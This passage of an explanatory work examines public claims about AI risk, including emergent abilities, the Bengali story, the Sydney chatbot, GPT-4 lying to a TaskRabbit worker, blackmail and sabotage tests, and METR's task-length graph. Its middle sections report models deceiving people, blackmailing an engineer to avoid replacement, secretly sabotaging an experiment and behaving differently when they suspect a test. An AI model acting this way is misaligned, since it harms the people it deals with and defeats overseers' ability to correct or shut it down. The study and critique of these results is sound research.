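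The third warning of that spring cited no achievement. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a short preamble explains that people find it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

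The statement gives no reasoning for a reader to check. Its persuasive force comes from its signatories, who may have had quite different reasons for signing. It also gives no probability. The signatories agreed that the risk deserves priority, which could be true of a small risk if the harm were great enough. The press release's headline went further and placed the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War".

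Many outlets linked the extinction statement to chatbots, which it did not mention. Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* began with the rise of ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard, recalled earlier warnings from Musk and others, and described the statement as "effectively confirming those fears". But the statement was a single sentence that gave no evidence, so it could confirm only that more people shared the fears. Fortune (2023) introduced Hinton as a pioneer of the technology behind ChatGPT, which millions of people were using, before reporting his regret over how people could misuse the technology. Later that year, the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* described him as warning of an existential threat from the rapid development of ChatGPT and PaLM, a Google language model. By then he said he had no regrets, because of the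 technology's enormous potential.

### The program that "taught itself" Bengali

PaLM had already featured in one of the most widely shared AI stories of the spring. On 16 April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report from inside Google. According to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, the narrator called "emergent properties" the most mysterious issue in AI and said that some systems were teaching themselves skills that nobody expected them to have. The narrator said one Google program had adapted on its own after someone prompted it in "the language of Bangladesh, which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that with very little prompting the program could now translate "all of Bengali".

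Google had in fact trained the program on Bengali. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, pointed to the company's paper on PaLM. BuzzFeed News reported that, according to the paper, Bengali made up 0.026 percent of the training data. Google trained PaLM on about 780 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words, so roughly 200 million of them were Bengali. Mitchell said that no AI could speak a language well without having had access to it.

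Google replied that it had never claimed otherwise. A spokesperson said PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, but nobody had trained it to translate or to answer questions. A year earlier Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that PaLM had never been trained on matching sentences in Bengali and English. That claim is narrower and more interesting than the claim that PaLM learned a language from nothing. A person who reads a great deal in two languages may be able to translate between them without being taught to translate.

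The narrower claim did not spread as widely. Quartz repeated the claim that the system had taught itself Bengali without training in the language, and suggested that the interview might add to worries about AI developing skills against its programmers' wishes. CBS News' *The AI revolution*, the network's written version of the report, does not mention Bengali.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The broadcast used the technical term "emergent" loosely. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so researchers could not have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, scored close to zero on arithmetic problems such as adding three-digit numbers. At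 13 billion, the score rose sharply.

Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suspected a flaw in the design. Google later built PaLM with 540 billion parameters and no such redesign, and it beat chance, so the earlier failure did not prove a permanent limit. If new models can gain abilities suddenly, one may gain a dangerous ability before anyone has prepared for it. The pause letter refers to this possibility when it describes a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

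A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and the marker gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and errors in different digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p* × *p* × *p* × *p* × *p*, or *p*⁵. A steady improvement on single digits then looks like this:

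| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 of 5 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 2 of 5 | 1% |
| 60% | 3 of 5 | 8% |
| 80% | 4 of 5 | 33% |
| 100% | 5 of 5 | 100% |

The middle column rises by one digit at a time, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a model in the first row would almost certainly score zero and seem to have no ability at all, and a model in the second row would do so about a third of the time.

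Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models. When they kept the same answers but counted how many digits were wrong, the jump in arithmetic became a smooth rise. When they kept the strict marking but asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of the abilities other researchers had listed as emergent in BIG-bench appeared under just two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model ranks the right option first. Under the second rule, a model choosing between two options gets no credit whether it assigns the right one a probability of 30 or 49 percent, but gets full credit at 51 percent.

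The paper won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, according to AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024). Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) summarised it as showing that language models are no greater than the sum of their parts. But Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, and found that small models assigned steadily higher probability to right answers while their scores stayed flat. They did not think this explained everything, and other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the new paper did not fully dispel the idea of emergence either.

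However, the strict pass-or-fail measure is often the one that matters. A bank, for example, has no use for a total with four of its five digits right. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, leaves open whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but grows smoothly on a finer one.

Later experiments found jumps that depend partly on chance. Before training begins, developers set a model's parameters at random. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that, near the size at which an ability appears, models that differ only in these starting values can fall into separate groups, some performing well and others badly. Because training large models from scratch is expensive, the researchers reset the upper layer of existing ones and trained them further. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning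 Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed small models of five sizes through training, with ten random starts for each size. Some abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned which earlier words in a text to attend to for that task. The largest model had 410 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot has, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to chatbots.

On this evidence, the choice of scoring rule explains many of the jumps that people reported in 2022, but not every sudden change. Forecasting has improved a little. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a method that gives small models extra training on a task and uses the results to predict whether the ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing. They caution that researchers found nearly all the known early warning signs by looking back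 at finished training runs.

We can't infer from any of this how capable AI will eventually become, because smooth progress can go as far as sudden progress. Smooth progress does make extrapolation more reliable, and a person who fears superintelligence might find the 2023 result reassuring because it means more warning.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" objection

Mitchell and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who also criticised the Bengali story, objected to the pause letter too. With Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major, they had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), a paper that describes harms of large language models, such as the biases they absorb from their training text, and warns that people tend to read understanding into fluent text. The letter's first note lists this paper among twelve works that support its statement that AI with "human-competitive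 intelligence" can pose profound risks.

At the end of March 2023 the four published a reply. They objected that the letter credited machines with the kind of intelligence their paper had warned readers not to imagine. They wrote that people and companies were already causing harm, so attention to hypothetical powerful minds helped those companies avoid responsibility. They wanted regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for the results. Bender made a similar point to BuzzFeed News about the *60 Minutes* report, saying that talk of mysterious emergent properties makes it harder to create appropriate regulation.

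Max Tegmark, the institute's president and one of the signatories, replied in an interview with Reuters that citing a paper meant only that it supported that particular sentence, and that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention. The letter gives some support to his second point, since it mentions propaganda and jobs before nonhuman minds and also asks for liability and independent audits. But his defence of the citation is weak, because the sentence is about systems with human-competitive intelligence, and the paper's criticisms of language models do not depend on the models having such intelligence.

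The pause also would not have addressed most of the critics' concerns. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explain that it would not have stopped the use of systems already on the market. A company could have kept using a biased hiring tool that ran on GPT-3, for example.

### What became of the letter's concerns

The signatories were right that the companies were in a race none of them would easily leave. No major laboratory stopped training because of the letter, and several have since released systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute now asks for more than a pause. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has 134,015 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

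Their claim that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the most powerful systems has also held up fairly well. Barez and colleagues, who survey research on what happens inside models, still find a wide gap between what models can do and what researchers can explain. They judge that standard safety training is not robust against a model that behaves well only while its developers are testing it. Researchers can now trace some of the mechanisms inside a model, so it is somewhat too strong to say that no one can understand these systems.

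The evidence on propaganda is mixed. In the *60 Minutes* interview, Pichai expected it to become easy to make a video of someone saying things they never said, and it has. But the existence of the tools does not show that such material has flooded the news or changed what people believe.

The letter's largest concerns have not come true. Nobody has automated away all the jobs, and no nonhuman minds have replaced people or taken control of civilisation. This is only weak evidence against the letter, because its signatories gave no date for any of these things. Some readers in 2023 may have had the impression that the models immediately after GPT-4 would bring disaster. The evidence against that impression is stronger, because companies built those models without the pause and none of these things followed.

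## Threats and deception in chatbot transcripts and tests

Journalists found signs of danger in three stories about how chatbots behaved. A search chatbot told a reporter that it loved him and wanted to be free, GPT-4 lied to a worker it had hired, and, in a test, models from several companies blackmailed a fictional man who was about to shut them down. People had steered all three episodes more than many readers realised.

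### Sydney

In early February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using technology from OpenAI. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked with it for about two hours on the evening of 14 February. He told The Ringer (2023) that he began after seeing screenshots from people testing the chatbot's limits. He brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of their personality that people hide, and pressed the chatbot to describe its own. It replied that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free and alive. Later it said that its name was Sydney, Microsoft's code name for the project, that it loved Roose, and that he was unhappy in his marriage.

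The Times put the exchange on its front page, Fortune (2023) reported. A week earlier, Roose had written that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. He took that back in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023). He no longer thought that factual errors were the biggest problem with these models, and worried instead that the technology would learn how to influence its users (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *NYT’s Kevin Roose receives disturbing chat from Bing ChatGPT; Microsoft announces changes*, 2023).

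Roose's questions partly explain the chatbot's answers. A language model continues a text in a way that fits what came before, so a question about dark wishes is likely to produce an answer that describes some. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compares the conversation to improvised theatre, where performers accept what their partner offers and build on it. On this reading, "I want to be free" reflects the scene Roose had set and is very little evidence of what a machine wants.

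The declarations of love are harder to explain this way, because Roose had not asked for them and the chatbot returned to them when he changed the subject. Other users had trouble with the chatbot without mentioning Jung. Fortune (2023) reported that Bing had insisted the year was 2022 and told testers who corrected it to "change their attitude". It told the philosopher Seth Lazar, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Fortune later reported that Sydney had also unsettled users months before the launch. The chatbot was erratic, even if Roose drew out its most quotable lines.

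Sydney could not carry out its threats because it could do little except search the web and write replies. Microsoft soon placed limits on the chatbot, including on the length of its conversations. These limits prevented another two-hour exchange like Roose's but did not show why his had gone wrong.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

A month later OpenAI released GPT-4 along with a description of some safety tests. ARC Evals, a non-profit group now called METR, had tested whether the model could act independently, for example by getting money and copying itself. During one test GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not a robot and that it had a vision impairment.

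Vice told the story of a TaskRabbit worker who didn't know GPT-4 had hired him. TechCentral wrote that the bot had "hit on the idea of lying to a human — all by itself" and called this "sci-fi stuff". The New York Times later included the episode in an article about how AI could destroy humanity.

ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* gives a much fuller account, with most of the transcript. The researchers and the model contributed different parts:

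| Part of the episode | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The plan to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service | Researchers, in the opening instructions |
| A TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 | Researchers |
| The job description and the messages to the worker | GPT-4 |
| Operating the web browser | A researcher, following GPT-4's commands |
| The idea of asking the same worker to solve another CAPTCHA | A researcher, who deleted GPT-4's own idea |
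| The decision to hide that it was a machine, and the excuse | GPT-4 |

GPT-4 had suggested passing the puzzle to another copy of itself, which could not have seen it either. The researcher replaced this suggestion with a sentence pointing out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. ARC Evals explains that it allowed such help at the time because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. OpenAI's description ends with the worker providing the answer, but the attempt failed because the puzzle had expired by the time GPT-4 submitted it.

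TechCentral therefore reported the lie correctly but misdescribed how GPT-4 got into a position to tell it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that people who cite the story often leave out the researchers' part. It also objects that nobody can check for hints that encouraged the lie, because the prompts and transcript are not public. That objection is slightly overstated, since a transcript has been published and contains no instruction to deceive the worker. However, ARC Evals withheld the exact wording of its prompts, and the false name may have nudged the model towards playing a person.

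The episode shows that GPT-4 could produce a suitable lie without anyone suggesting it, but one run is not enough to estimate how often it would do so.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4 with a long report on its safety tests. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison quotes the part that drew the most attention. The testers gave the model access to emails implying that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

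The following month Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies. The models worked as agents, which could take actions such as sending email. Each had a goal to pursue for a fictional company, whose emails contained the plan to shut the model down and the compromising secret. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone. But the company's leaders had already approved the shutdown, a sympathetic employee had tried to talk them out of it, and the model had no technical way to prevent it.

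VentureBeat reported that leading models from the major companies chose blackmail in 65 to 96 percent of runs when they faced both a goal conflict and the threat of replacement. Claude Opus 4 had the highest rate, 96 percent, which VentureBeat put in its headline. The article said the systems "didn't just malfunction when pushed into corners" but had deliberately chosen to do harm.

Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers saw such consistency across companies as a sign of "a more fundamental risk", but also included their caveat that they had deliberately limited the models' choices. The headline figure should be reported with that caveat, because a model that blackmails someone when it has almost no other option may well choose another option when it has one.

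Some evidence supports the word "deliberately". In a reasoning sample that Anthropic later published, a model wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" and then concluded that its goal mattered more. A person who wrote that would be acting deliberately, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its decision, so this is weaker evidence than a human confession.

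The 96 percent is also easy to mistake for a rate in ordinary use, which depends on both how often agents meet such a situation and what they do in it. If, hypothetically, one task in a million put an agent in this position and it then blackmailed someone 96 percent of the time, the overall rate would be 0.000001 × 0.96, or slightly less than one in a million tasks. If one task in ten thousand put an agent in this position, the overall rate would be a hundred times higher. Anthropic measured only the 96 percent, and nobody knew how often agents met such a situation in ordinary use.

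### Did the models think it was real?

A model's threat in a test is weaker evidence of danger if the model was treating the test as fiction. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test or a real situation before acting. It chose blackmail far more often when it concluded that the situation was real than when it concluded that it was in a test.

The result is evidence against dismissing the blackmail as play-acting, and it suggests that tests could make a model look safer than it is. But it is only a correlation, since something else in a run may have influenced both the conclusion the model wrote and the action it chose. To establish cause, an experimenter would have to change the model's belief and see whether its behaviour changed too.

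In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained small models on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document stated its fact at the start, so that the models would learn to treat any statement in that position as something they already knew. In principle, a tester could then convince a model that it was not in a test. They found no clear benefit in their first attempts to use the method in safety tests, because the small models often acted as if they believed the test scenarios anyway. Large models may react differently.

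### What the ape experiments have to do with it

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, compare research on "scheming" to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming is when an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water" and "bird". The press and many scientists were enchanted. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

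The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, seldom asked what simpler process could produce them, and badly wanted a particular answer. Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in much of the work on scheming. Most of the people doing that work belong to a small community that already expects superintelligence soon, and many results appear in blog posts without peer review. Newspapers then report them with references to science fiction.

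On the blackmail test, they point out that Anthropic's own supplementary material describes how the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They argue that the result therefore reveals little about the model's tendency to blackmail when nobody has set up the situation to encourage it. A frightening story can also make an ordinary result seem sinister. For example, a tester might tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. If the model wavered between the two, nobody would take this as a sign of danger. A model that wavers between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down may be doing the same thing.

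The comparison with desserts fits the shutdown tests, in which models wavered between two instructions, better than it fits the blackmail. The blackmailing models found a threat that no instruction had mentioned and used it. A company that deployed such an agent would want to know about this, whatever the explanation.

Researchers who build these tests can also reply that they never meant to measure how often models misbehave. Other researchers had earlier put a model under pressure to make money, and it traded on inside information and hid this from its manager. They called their result an "existence proof" and declined to draw conclusions about how likely the behaviour was in practice. One real example, even under artificial conditions, is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. After May 2025, customers could no longer assume that a commercial model with extensive safety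 training would never blackmail anyone.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to a possible danger, but they object that the caveats disappear as other people cite the work, and that a single case may be an accident. When a tennis player wrongly calls a serve out, spectators need to see whether it happens again before they call it cheating. That doubt applies to the TaskRabbit lie but hardly to the blackmail, which Claude Opus 4 repeated in nearly every run. The better reason to be careful about the blackmail result is that the scenario was artificial.

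They also answer those who think a dangerous ability is worrying whatever the model's tendencies. A model that can deceive people but always follows instructions is still a risk, they write, but a different kind, because its owners can tell it to stop. They don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they grant that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because chimpanzees were not getting more capable every few months.

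### Why the models chose blackmail

The disagreement is partly about causes. Developers first train a model on text, then train it to behave like a helpful assistant. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in May, reports experiments on whether the second stage had accidentally encouraged blackmail or had failed to remove a tendency left over from the first.

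The researchers concluded that it was mainly the second of these. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its training in good behaviour used ordinary conversations, in which the model had no tools and took no actions. The researchers think that when the model was given an inbox and a crisis, it treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. It probably learned how such an AI behaves from science fiction.

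Several results fit this account. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour may have been tied to the Claude character. The researchers also reduced misbehaviour in the tests by training models on invented stories about AIs that behave well, even though the stories were not about blackmail. A large set of such stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

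Training on thousands of transcripts much like the tests, in which an AI declined to do something unethical, lowered the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests surprisingly little, from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The researchers then matched that result with a dataset about one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

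These experiments are better evidence about what reduces blackmail than about what caused it. A treatment can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem, as aspirin does for a headache. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work.

If they are right, the critics' comparison with an actor was fairly apt. The Next Web (2026) objected that this is no comfort, since playing an evil AI does as much harm as being one. That is true for the victim of a blackmail email, but the cause matters a great deal for a forecast about superintelligence. Bostrom's argument that staying in operation serves almost any goal would apply more strongly as systems got better at planning. A habit picked up from stories need not grow with ability, and developers can apparently weaken it with different stories. The evidence favours stories as the explanation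 for the 2025 models' behaviour, but more capable models could still arrive at Bostrom's reasoning without learning it from fiction.

### After the fix

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) has had a blackmail rate of zero in the test. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, used such scenarios to check whether a new way of prompting improved models' ethics. None of the models they tested took the harmful action with or without it, so they could not measure any improvement and suggested using harder, less well-known scenarios.

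A zero on a famous test raises the same worry about contamination as GPT-4's bar exam score. Anthropic trained two models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios built like the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Anthropic did not train those later models on such scenarios, so their zeros are stronger evidence, though their training text may have included descriptions of the test. The Next Web obscured this difference by reporting that the fix used stories of AIs in "the same kinds of cornering scenarios". The most useful training material was unlike the test, which is the main reason to hope that the improvement extends beyond it.

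In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in 14 recent models from six companies and found new problems. In one simulation, the model worked as a research agent in an AI laboratory and objected to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and one other model acted covertly once. The other ten models in this simulation never acted covertly, although many interfered openly.

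Gemini's results also don't clearly support the idea that models behave better when they suspect a test. Gemini sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote that the situation might be a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. There were too few runs to show a difference in either direction.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they had adjusted the scenario while trying it on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates are also imprecise. By their statistical method, a model that misbehaved in none of its 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16 percent in that scenario.

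Some coercive behaviour has now happened outside simulations. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. When a volunteer who maintains the program rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. Together with the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, this incident is strong evidence that agents can do harm outside the invented companies used in tests. To estimate how often agents behave this way, researchers would also need to know how many agents were at work and how many behaved well when they met a similar obstacle.

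Kutasov and colleagues judge that models are not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic. They do not know whether their training methods will still work once models are that capable.

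## Coding ability and the graph of task lengths

A model that deceives or threatens people can do more harm if it is more capable, and the best-known measure of growing capability is a graph from METR, the non-profit group that tested GPT-4 on TaskRabbit under its old name, ARC Evals. Each point represents an AI model, and its height shows the length of task the model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, in 2019, to many hours for the best models of early 2026.

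METR's tasks nearly all involve software, but people have used the graph to support claims about office jobs, AGI and human extinction.

### How METR measures a task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 computer-marked tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out the shell script, a kind of small program, from four files. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing financial trades run many times faster.

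METR measured how long the tasks take by paying professionals with about five years' experience to do them, and recorded more than 800 attempts. For each task, the researchers took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives a single slow worker less influence than the ordinary average does. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

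People also failed nearly half the time on the two sets of longer tasks, succeeding in 286 of 558 attempts. METR left the failures out of its timings because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Counting them would have made the tasks, and therefore the models' horizons, look longer.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands and see the results. In Kwa and colleagues' formula, the chance that a model completes a task is

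p = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the task's length for a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the model's horizon, log *h* − log *t* is zero, so the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or one half. The researchers choose the values of *h* and β that best fit the model's successes and failures.

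Kwa and colleagues found that models could do tasks with 80 percent reliability only if the tasks were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. Suppose that a model has a horizon of 320 minutes and succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks one-fifth as long. With natural logarithms, β is then about 0.86, and the formula gives these predictions:

| Length of the task for a person | Model's chance of success |
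|---|---|
| 64 minutes | 80% |
| 320 minutes | 50% |
| 27 hours | 20% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 5% |

The last row is a guess, since the longest tasks in the set take about 30 hours.

The five hours in a five-hour time horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps the graph. A model with that horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on five-hour tasks, but its chances differ from task to task. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

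### From three and a half minutes to sixteen hours

In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these figures, among others:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
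| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the graph, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Researchers need enough failed tasks to find the length at which a model's success rate falls to half. METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had timed people on five of them. As of August 2026 METR had added no newer model.

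The horizon's growth rate depends on the starting year and the choice of tasks. METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. On the older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks raised the estimated horizon for GPT-5 by 55 percent and lowered the one for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 by 57 percent, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

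METR also corrected a statistical mistake. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones. The figures in the table predate the correction.

### A working month by 2027 or 2028

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to tasks that take a person a month of working time, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often become useful after about that long. They also cite Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, who argued that an AI able to outperform most experts who are given a month for a task would be better than people at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. But Ngo meant an AI that could do this at any kind of work, and Kwa and colleagues say they are forecasting only software tasks.

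In the newer figures, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 320 minutes. A working month is 10,020 minutes, about 31 times as long, so the horizon has to double about five times (a factor of 32) to reach it. Starting from November 2025, five doublings would take 445 days at 89 days each, ending in February 2027, or 980 days at 196 days each, ending in the middle of 2028.

Uncertainty about the starting point changes these dates less than one might expect. If the starting point is anywhere in Opus 4.5's interval, the fast trend reaches month-long tasks between October 2026 and May 2027, and the slow one between December 2027 and January 2029. The 20 percent correction adds one or two months. Even if every horizon were overstated tenfold, reaching month-long tasks would take only 3.3 additional doublings, or ten more months at the fast rate and about 21 at the slow one.

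Errors that affect all the tasks equally therefore change the forecast only a little, but a change in the growth rate changes it a lot. Kwa and colleagues expected that training models to act independently, and eventually using AI to do AI research, would probably speed up the trend, while limits on the growth of computing could slow it down. In March 2025, their central estimate for when AI would handle month-long tasks was mid-2029, but they said it could happen in 2027 if the faster recent trend continued.

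Their forecast is also for a model that fails half the time. If the 80 percent horizon stays five times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, it will reach a month about 2.3 doublings later, which adds seven months on the fast trend and 15 on the slow one. One of the paper's main authors, who later listed the paper's limitations for METR, writes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more. He adds that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require far more tasks, about 300 very varied ones for each range of lengths.

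### What a month-long horizon would leave open

A model with a month-long horizon on software might still be unable to book a flight on an unfamiliar website. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer by looking at the screen. The horizons were growing in a similar way but from very different levels. According to the list of limitations, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models see poorly. That gap is five to seven doublings, or about three years at the slow rate. The same list gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

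*Where's my ten minute AGI?* makes the same point with OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People completed about 73 percent of them, typically in less than two minutes each, while the best systems at the time scored a little over 40 percent. But models could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read. A single horizon for all intellectual work would average over these differences, and an employer could learn little from it about any particular job.

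The comparison also depends on which people METR times. When METR tested models on real problems from its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them than the staff who maintained the code. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the staff's times did. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the code might finish it in 7 to 24 minutes.

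Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite right answer, and the model doesn't have to negotiate with anyone. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the model is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks, even after the researchers accounted for task length. They improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy tasks, which is some evidence that messiness delays progress without stopping it. But even the messier tasks are simpler than a normal job, so the result may not apply to real work.

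For very long tasks, it becomes unclear what the time horizon means. Most projects that take months involve working with other people, but METR's tasks do not. The author asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with normal help from a manager, or could replace the employee completely, and says the question can't be answered from METR's tasks.

No score on the bar exam marks the threshold of superintelligence, and no task length on the graph does either. A machine could reliably complete ordinary programming tasks that take a person a month and still have no ideas beyond those of the best human programmers.

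### How the graph reached the public

Early reports described the method fairly well but stated the result too broadly. IEEE Spectrum's *Large Language Models Are Improving Exponentially* explained that the 2030 forecast applied to software tasks and 50 percent reliability. But it also said the models' "capabilities" were doubling every seven months, although METR had measured only the length of the tasks. By February 2026 the wording was looser. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was "getting twice as good" every seven months and that the latest results had moved the mood "from feverish to panicked".

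A task that takes twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard. In "This is the most misunderstood graph in AI," published that month, MIT Technology Review quoted the AI researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who doubted that a longer task is necessarily harder. In METR's own set of tasks, length accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in how often models succeed. But on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it needs, did not predict whether models succeeded. METR's author says he still doesn't know why.

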